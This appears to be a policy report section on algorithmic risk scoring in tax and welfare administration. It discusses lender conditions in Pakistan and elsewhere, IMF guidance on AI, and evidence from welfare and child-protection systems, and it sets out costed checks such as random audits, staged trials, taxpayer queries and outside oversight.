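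Bangladesh's IMF programme, approved in January 2023, included a benchmark to set up compliance risk management units in the VAT and customs wings of its revenue board. The benchmark required staff and a method of choosing risky cases, but the board could decide what software to use.

In Kenya, revenue pressure mainly led to higher taxes. The government proposed the 2024 Finance Bill, which included a data-protection exemption for tax collection, during an IMF programme with revenue goals. The timing alone isn't evidence that the IMF asked for the exemption. In March 2025 Kenya and the IMF agreed not to complete the programme's last review, so a programme can end early if a country misses its goals.

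The World Bank's Pakistan Raises Revenue project, approved in 2019, tied $320 million of its $400 million to results. These covered simpler taxes, better enforcement, easier compliance and stronger institutions. The rest of the money was mainly for technology and technical help. The project also aimed to raise the number of active taxpayers from about 1.2 million to at least 3.5 million.

A target for the number of taxpayers doesn't require an algorithm, but software is a cheap way to work towards it. An authority could automatically register everyone who owns a car and an electricity meter. Many of them might owe no tax, but they would have to file returns and could be penalised if they didn't. Pakistan's IMF programme raises the same concern, because it has a performance criterion of at least 1 million new tax returns in the year to June 2026. Paying only for returns that report taxable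 income would reduce the incentive to register people who owe nothing, although some newly registered people could then be tempted to hide their taxable income.

### The IMF's technical notes on AI

The IMF has also published advice specifically about AI. *Understanding Artificial Intelligence in Tax and Customs Administration* (Aslett, González and colleagues, 2024) is written for senior officials, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Compliance Risk Analysis* (Aslett, Cantens and colleagues, 2025) is for technical staff. Neither note is IMF policy, and each carries a disclaimer that it "should not be reported as representing the views of the IMF", its Board or its management. A government therefore can't break a loan agreement by ignoring them.

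The 2024 note recommends ten actions built around "use cases", meaning particular uses of AI, such as ranking importers for inspection. An authority should first adopt a formal AI policy and a strategy, and teach staff about their duty of care. It should then keep an inventory of use cases, submit them to legal and ethical review, and assess the risks of each new use case before introducing it. Once a system is in use, the authority should disclose it prominently, publish the inventory regularly, keep a human involved "where appropriate", and evaluate whether the system performs well and serves its purpose.

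For the risk assessment, Aslett and colleagues provide a method tailored to tax and customs work. The 2025 note recommends the same method for generative AI. Authorities are to apply it to each use case separately, which makes sense because the harm a model can do depends on its task. A mistake in calculating tax bills can bankrupt a trader, whereas a mistake in summarising the same tax law for a trainee can embarrass an official.

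An assessment before launch can't predict everything, as Amsterdam found with its welfare model. Evaluating the system in use, which is the last action in the note, is therefore at least as important. But an authority with few staff is more likely to skip this evaluation than the assessment, because the system is already running and nobody is waiting for approval.

The words "where appropriate" also leave room for disagreement. Ghana could argue that its customs officers meet this standard, although they can't lower Publican AI's values. A stricter version would require that the official be able to raise or lower the result.

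The 2025 note is more enthusiastic but also more cautious. It demonstrates how generative AI can research tax questions, analyse information and write code to examine data, and predicts that "AI's utility may soon eclipse that of human analysts". But it describes these demonstrations as experimental. Its five guidelines are to understand when to use the technology, make humans accountable for the results, train staff, build a secure store of compliance information, and adopt the tools slowly.

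Both notes warn that AI can be biased. The 2024 note adds that a model trained on old cases may target some taxpayers unfairly and overlook new kinds of fraud. Pakistan's switch to auditing only high-risk cases would worsen this problem, known as selective labels, if the FBR trained a model on the audit results. The IMF's programme staff and the people who write its technical notes could usefully coordinate on this risk.

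### Lender-financed scoring in Jordan and Serbia

The World Bank has financed welfare scoring systems on a larger scale than any system known to select tax audits. In Jordan, it supported the cash transfer programme Takaful, which uses an algorithm to rank families from poorest to least poor. Human Rights Watch found in its 2023 report *Automated Neglect* that the algorithm estimated a family's poverty from 57 indicators, including its water and electricity use and whether it owned a car.

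Indicators such as electricity use and car ownership can mislead. A family in a badly insulated flat may use more electricity than a richer family in a better one, and someone may need an old car to reach a low-paid job. Human Rights Watch argued that Takaful's ranking excluded people in need, and that Jordan should move towards benefits for everyone. The World Bank and the Jordanian fund that runs Takaful defended targeting as a way to direct limited money to the poorest. A country that can afford to help only some families has to choose among them, and leaving the choice to officials would bring its own errors. But that doesn't justify using a poor indicator when a family can show that it is wrong.

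Serbia introduced its Social Card registry in March 2022 with World Bank support. The registry combines records on people's income, property and households from several government databases and alerts social workers to changes that might end a person's benefits. Amnesty International's *Trapped by Automation* (2023) described people who lost support because the data were wrong or misleading. In one case, a Roma woman lost her benefits after the system treated a one-off payment towards her daughter's funeral as income. Amnesty said Roma people and people with disabilities were particularly affected.

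Serbia's government replied that the registry makes payments fairer and that social workers make the decisions. But a social worker with hundreds of alerts may have little time to question each one. A local rights group, the A11 Initiative, asked for the source code and was refused, so outsiders couldn't check how the system generated alerts. The number of people on social assistance fell after the registry began. Some may have left because they found work, and the totals don't distinguish them from people the system wrongly excluded.

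A tax authority could use the same records to look for undeclared income. A car that makes a family look too rich for help under Takaful could also make a trader look richer than her declared income suggests. If the car actually belongs to her brother, either system would overestimate her wealth. The tax error may be easier to contest if it leads only to an audit, since an inspector can ask about the car before she loses any money.

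### Whether lenders push risky automation

Pakistan's documents support the claim that lenders push governments into risky automation. The IMF has set deadlines for central case selection, measures success by quick payment, and has now made revenue a binding condition. The government also has to divide its attention among the programme's many conditions. The May 2026 review lists 44 earlier structural benchmarks, many of them completed, and 11 new ones. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office noted in 2018 that the burden of many conditions on a country's capacity was a long-standing concern. A tax authority that has to finish an audit policy by August may postpone testing whether the selection system works.

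But the government has gone further than these conditions require. In June 2026 the finance minister announced a "faceless" tax administration, according to Farooq's *No More Direct Audits* (ARY News, 2026). *Tax Officers Could Start Leaving FBR* (ProPakistani, 2026) reports that in July the government presented a technology-driven model that would gradually replace officer-led administration. Under the IMF programme, by contrast, hiring more than 800 auditors counts as progress.

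The finance ministry has also said that many of the programme's measures continued reforms the government had already begun, Dawn reported. Governments have a reason to say this, since they don't want voters to think that a lender writes their policies. Another government might blame the IMF for an unpopular reform it wanted anyway. Statements by governments or lenders are therefore weak evidence of who first proposed a measure. Draft agreements would be better evidence, but governments and lenders rarely publish them.

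Lenders also have a good reason to limit officials' discretion. In July 2026 the FBR tightened its promotion rules in response to IMF concerns and denied postings to 32 officers over their integrity, according to Geo News' *FBR tightens promotion rules, prioritises officers' financial integrity* (2026). Requiring written reasons for dropping an audit case serves the same purpose, because an officer can no longer quietly spare a friend's firm. The rule doesn't need advanced software, since an authority could apply it to a list that inspectors drew up by hand.

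The evidence from Pakistan supports a narrower criticism of the IMF than the usual one, namely that its programme creates dangerous incentives. The IMF asks for revenue and for central, risk-based audit selection, and leaves the choice of algorithm to the government. But the FBR has to report how much audited taxpayers pay within 120 days, and not how many of them were right to object.

In October 2026, when IMF staff and the government reached agreement on the fourth review, the IMF again named better risk-based audits, digital invoicing and third-party data as priorities (IMF, 2026). *Aurangzeb briefs IMF on economic performance ahead of $1.2b loan review* (Dunya News, 2026) reports that the Board is due to consider the review on 11 December. A later review could add an indicative target for the number of objections the FBR decides late. The programme already has an indicative target for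 refunds, so the IMF has accepted that a revenue target needs a limit on how the FBR treats taxpayers.

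## Checks that a revenue authority with few staff can run

Even a revenue authority with few staff can run some checks on its software and invite outsiders to run others. It doesn't have to wait for a lender or a court to restrain the software. In the earlier example, the model flags 875 of the authority's 10,000 firms as bogus. Of those flagged, 400 are bogus and 475 are honest.

### Random audits

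If inspectors visit only the firms at the top of the list, the authority learns how often the model is right there and nothing about the rest. To measure precision across the whole list, a computer has to draw flagged firms by lot, and inspectors have to examine every firm it draws. The number of audits needed is

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²

where *p* is the expected precision and *m* is the margin of error. The figure 1.96 means that about 95 of every 100 such samples would give an answer within the margin. An authority that doesn't know its precision should assume 50%, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of 10 percentage points, the formula gives 96.04, so 97 audits. Because the list has only 875 firms, a standard correction, *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) ÷ 875), reduces this to 87.

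| Margin of error | Random audits | Work at half a day each | Work at 19 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 41 | 21 days | 779 days |
| 10 points | 87 | 44 days | 1,653 days |
| 5 points | 268 | 134 days | 5,092 days |

The half-day needed to check whether a firm exists is a guess. Senegal's inspectors spent an average of 19 days on each audit that the risk score had selected. If an inspector works 220 days a year, 87 such audits would occupy seven or eight inspectors for a year, and few low-capacity authorities could spare that many. They could spread the audits over three years, but the model and the firms may change in that time.

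Random audits of unflagged firms can reveal evaders that the model misses. If 100 such audits find no bogus firm, the authority can be fairly confident that fewer than 3% of unflagged firms are bogus, but that could still be about 270 firms.

Comparing regions takes even more audits. With 100 random audits of flagged firms in the capital and 100 in the north, the margin of error on the difference in precision is about 14 points. The authority would probably notice if flags were right 70% of the time in the capital and 45% in the north, but it could easily miss a gap between 60% and 50%.

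The International Growth Centre recommends random audits and periodic rechecks to remedy selective labels. The evidence for random audits is good, since the studies of Pakistan and of racial gaps in American audits both depended on them. But random audits cost revenue, because each one replaces an audit that would probably have found more.

### A trial with a comparison group

Random audits show whether the flags are right, but even an accurate model may add little to what officials already do, as in the Indian trial. To measure what the model adds, the authority needs a comparison group of similar cases that officials handle without it.

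The cheapest method is to introduce the system in stages. An authority with 20 tax offices could choose ten at random to start in January and the others to start in July, then compare the two groups on tax collected, days worked and bills overturned. With only four offices, chance might put the two richest in the same group, so it would be better to choose cases at random within each office.

Introducing the system in stages requires few extra inspections, but it delays any gain. If the system would raise 100 million francs a year, making half of the tax base wait six months costs 25 million. If the system doesn't work, those taxpayers avoid six months of its mistakes.

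The trial is worth running even when an algorithm promises gains as large as those reported for Paraguay's customs. The International Growth Centre reports that the share of inspected shipments containing fraud rises from 18% to 73% with the algorithm, while full inspections fall by around 70%. At those rates, 100 ordinary inspections find 18 frauds and 30 targeted ones find about 22. The gain will last only if officers follow the algorithm's ranking and traders don't learn which shipments get through, and a trial of several months would test both.

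Software that issues bills should first do a dry run, calculating the bills without sending them. Officials can then investigate 100 randomly chosen bills and count how many are wrong. A dry run of Robodebt could have exposed the averaging error before anyone received a bill. The IMF's risk-assessment method, by contrast, relies on officials to foresee such harm before launch.

### Review by an official

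Governments often defend an algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. That protects taxpayers only if the official is able and willing to disagree with the software. The closest good evidence comes from child protection in the United States, where some counties give a risk score to the staff who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate.

A child-welfare risk score helped in two randomised trials. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial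 gaps.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial with 4,681 cases in which teams of about five social workers could look up an algorithm's score from 1 to 20. Access to the score cut children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply follow the score, and notes from their meetings suggest that it drew their attention to things it did not measure, such as recent changes in a family. Grimon and Mills calculate that staff with the score did better than the score alone would have done. That result is less certain than the fall in admissions, because legal and practical obstacles prevented the trial from including a group of cases decided by the algorithm alone.

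Child welfare workers in Douglas County, Colorado, mostly ignored the risk scores available to them. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of discussions about 207 referrals there. Some teams had access to a score, which they were supposed to open only after their first discussion. They welcomed scores that matched their own judgement, dismissed those in the middle of the range, and explained away the rest. Their reasons were often sensible, since the score took no account of the new report. The study found only two decisions that a score had changed. However, the sample is small and dates from soon after the tool's introduction.

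Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, had far more data, with about 130,000 observations from a county where a technical fault let teams see the scores in the morning but not in the afternoon. Access to the score made staff slightly less likely to pursue low-risk referrals but had no such effect on high-risk ones, and the score's influence faded over time.

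The opposite danger is that busy staff defer to the scores instead of using their own judgment. *Routinized Deference* (2025) compares American counties before and after they adopted such tools. The share of investigations that confirmed maltreatment fell by about 15%, and investigations took a week longer on average. The paper attributes this to staff deferring to the scores under time pressure. But it infers the deference from these results, which could have other explanations. For example, the scores could have led investigators to families where harm was harder to prove. This evidence of deference is therefore less direct than the evidence from the transcripts that staff ignore scores.

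All this applies better to audit selection than to tax bills. An agency choosing which family to investigate, like one choosing which firm to audit, is deciding where to send scarce staff. The social workers also had the caller's report, which the score left out. A tax official who reviews an automated bill may see only the records the software used, and so have little reason to disagree with the bill.

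Tax officers also face different pressures from social workers, who risk leaving a child in danger if they wrongly close a case. A tax officer who cancels a bill may be suspected of taking a bribe, so a cautious officer has reason to let a wrong bill stand. In Ghana, customs officers could not lower Publican AI's values at all.

Review is worth the staff time when the official has the power to cancel the bill and has information that the software lacked, such as the taxpayer's explanation. At 20 minutes each, reviewing 875 bills takes about 36 working days. The authority can test the reviewers with little effort by adding ten bills with deliberate mistakes. If they approve eight of the ten, the review is a formality. A supervisor would have to remove the planted bills before they reached taxpayers.

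### A query before the bill

A query is a letter or message that asks the taxpayer to explain a particular discrepancy before any debt exists. If the taxpayer doesn't reply, the file goes to an official, whereas with Senegal's initial notice, silence counts as agreement.

The query catches data errors that a taxpayer can easily recognise, such as a mistyped number or an invoice that the buyer entered a month late. Suppose that 300 of the 475 honest firms send convincing replies and none of the bogus ones can. The list shrinks from 875 firms to 575, of which 400 are bogus, so precision rises from 46% to 70%. An official still has to review the rest. If 400 firms reply in all and each reply takes 20 minutes to read, reading them takes about 17 days.

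Nezhad Nisi and colleagues compare choosing an error rate to cancer screening, where a false alarm is tolerable because further tests follow. When the state uses its coercive powers, a false alarm can do lasting harm. The query gives the taxpayer something like a second test before the state uses those powers.

There is little direct evidence on how many wrong bills queries prevent. Before Robodebt, Australian officials normally asked employers for details. The scheme's worst errors followed when it dropped that step, but it changed other things too. In Ecuador, customers of fake firms paid back $20.6 million within three months after the tax authority identified them, according to the International Growth Centre. This shows that contacting taxpayers can raise money when the authority has good information, but it does not show whether queries prevent wrong bills. An authority could test that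 by querying a random half of its flagged taxpayers and comparing how many bills it later had to cancel in each half.

A query also warns fraudsters, and a shell firm may vanish before the deadline. In such cases, the authority could ask a judge to freeze the firm's money. At a port, customs could release the goods against a guarantee for the disputed duty, so that the importer doesn't pay for storage while answering the query.

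### What to publish and what to keep secret

Tax authorities fear that explaining their systems will teach evaders how to avoid them. In *Breaking the Fiscal Omerta*, Hadwick argues that European authorities conceal far more than they need to. At least 18 of the EU's 27 member states use machine learning in tax administration, and all 18 use it to score risk, but only four have a law that mentions any of the systems. No member state has published a complete inventory. Hadwick adds that taxpayers can't obtain details even in court.

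Hadwick thinks knowing the risk factors would not help evaders much. A firm can't change its basic characteristics without creating a new discrepancy, and authorities can complete more than 95% of tax returns from third-party data alone.

This argument is much weaker in a low-capacity state. There is no third-party data on most Senegalese taxpayers, and a restaurant that sells for cash can declare whatever profit margin avoids a flag. Delhi's fake firms seem to have set their tax ratios in a similar way.

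The risk of taxpayers gaming the system comes mainly from publishing its thresholds. A restaurant that knows the system flags margins below 4% can declare 4.1%. If it knows only that low margins count, it has to guess what to declare, and a cautious guess raises its tax bill. On sales of 100 million francs, raising the declared margin from 2% to 6% adds 4 million francs to taxable profit and, at a 30% rate, 1.2 million to the tax.

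| Information | Value to an honest taxpayer | Value to an evader |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources, such as customs records | She can check them for mistakes | Low |
| Warning signs, such as a low margin | She can explain an unusual year | Moderate |
| Error rates | She can see how reliable a flag is | Almost none |
| Exact thresholds and weights | She can check her own score | High |

A low-capacity authority can publish its data sources and error rates while keeping its thresholds confidential. Useful error rates include the share of flagged taxpayers whom audits cleared and the share of bills that appeals overturned, both broken down by trade and region. If inspectors already record their results, publishing this information takes a few days a year. The International Growth Centre recommends a public register of AI uses, which would be consistent with the openness the Slovak Constitutional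 Court demanded.

Courts can test a secret model without publishing it. Hadwick proposes letting them submit altered cases and compare the results. A judge could change only a trader's district, from the north to the capital, and see whether the model still flags the trader. The test would miss bias that works through another variable, such as a trade that mostly northerners practise. Hadwick says the tool would cost nothing to build, but an authority whose supplier hosts the model might have to pay for it.

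### Auditors, regulators and ombudsmen

The public has to trust the authority's own counting unless someone else can check it. A national auditor is well placed to do so because it can examine confidential files and does not report to the head of the tax authority. It could take dated copies of the scores, sample 50 firms, recalculate their ranks, and ask why any firm near the top had not been audited. This would catch secret changes to the weights and favours to well-connected firms. Preparing the records would take the tax authority perhaps ten days, but the auditor would need someone who understands the model.

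After a 2025 review by TIGTA, the American tax inspectorate, the IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of the taxpayers it audits. The review followed up a racial gap in audits that academics had already measured, but auditors in poorer countries might have no such research to start from. Uganda's Auditor General already reports on delays in tax disputes, and could also report the share of automated flags that prove wrong.

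Data-protection bodies can check whether an authority may lawfully hold the data it uses. The Dutch regulator fined the tax administration for its blacklist, but only after the blacklist had done harm. Elsewhere, exemptions for tax may limit what regulators can do. An ombudsman can spot a pattern that would not be visible in individual appeals. If 40 traders complain about the same kind of mismatch, the fault is probably in the software, even if none of them could afford to appeal. However, ombudsmen usually can't order a remedy, and the Dutch ombudsman criticised the treatment of childcare claimants years before the government gave way.

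The African Tax Administration Forum could help its members develop such checks together. The Hewlett Foundation supports the forum's October 2026 project with Development Gateway, according to Awuor and Chewter Virk's *Unblocking Domestic Resource Mobilization through AI Tools*. The partners plan to survey members' readiness for AI and create a benchmark from the results. They will also assess three administrations in depth and help each write an AI strategy and a plan to carry it out. The project's stated aims focus more on preparing for AI than on checking systems already in use. But the partners could use the survey to ask how many flags proved wrong, and they could include in the three strategies a common test that other members could copy.

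### The gap in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes requirements such as human oversight on "high-risk" systems, but these do not apply to most tax software. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat software that flags welfare applications for possible fraud as high-risk, even if an official takes over each flagged case. They generally exclude from this category tax and customs software used for administrative work, such as a customs system that estimates how likely goods are to break the rules. Such software can still be high-risk if authorities also use it to detect crimes and it fits one of the Act's listed uses.

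The same tax authority could therefore face strict rules for a model that checks childcare benefits but not for one that selects VAT audits. Hadwick's article *Error 404*, written in 2023 about a draft of the Act, argues that the line between administration and crime doesn't work for tax. Intent is usually what makes an underpayment a crime, but the software predicts only the underpayment. Officials decide whether it was deliberate after the model has had its effect. Countries also define tax crimes differently, so identical software could be high-risk in one country and not in another.

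According to Hadwick, European authorities refuse to disclose their models on the grounds that disclosure could hamper criminal investigations. This makes it harder to defend the models' exemption from the high-risk rules, which applies because they count as administrative.

The requirements for standalone high-risk systems now take effect on 2 December 2027, according to Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm. Even after that date, an African authority that buys tax software from a European supplier can't assume that the software meets them. The authority would have to write the tests it wants into the contract.

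### Which checks to run first

The checks below are ranked roughly from cheapest to most expensive for the authority with 875 flagged firms. The figures for publication, outside oversight and the trial are guesses.

| Check | Staff time | Systems that need it most |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing inputs and error rates | 5 days a year | All |
| Outside oversight | 10 days, plus the auditor's time | Secret scores, automated bills |
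| Query to the taxpayer | 17 days | Bills, valuations, blocks |
| Review by an official | 36 days | Bills, valuations, blocks |
| Trial with a comparison group | 60 days once, plus any delayed revenue | Trained models, automated bills |
| Random audits, 10-point margin | 44 to 1,653 days | Audit lists, trained models |

The choice of checks should depend on how much power a system has, as well as on cost. A risk score that inspectors are free to ignore has the least power, and publication with a small random sample may be enough to restrain it. A score that binds inspectors also needs a trial, because they cannot drop a case that looks wrong to them.

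Every automated bill or valuation needs a query and a review by an official who can lower the amount as well as raise it. Blocks are the most urgent cases, because a trader starts losing money as soon as one takes effect. The authority should send a warning before imposing a block, and an official should be able to lift it the same day.

An authority that can't run these checks can give the software less power. If it has no staff to review 875 bills, it can give inspectors the same 875 names as a list of firms to visit. An honest firm near the top of the list would then get an inspection instead of a tax bill.
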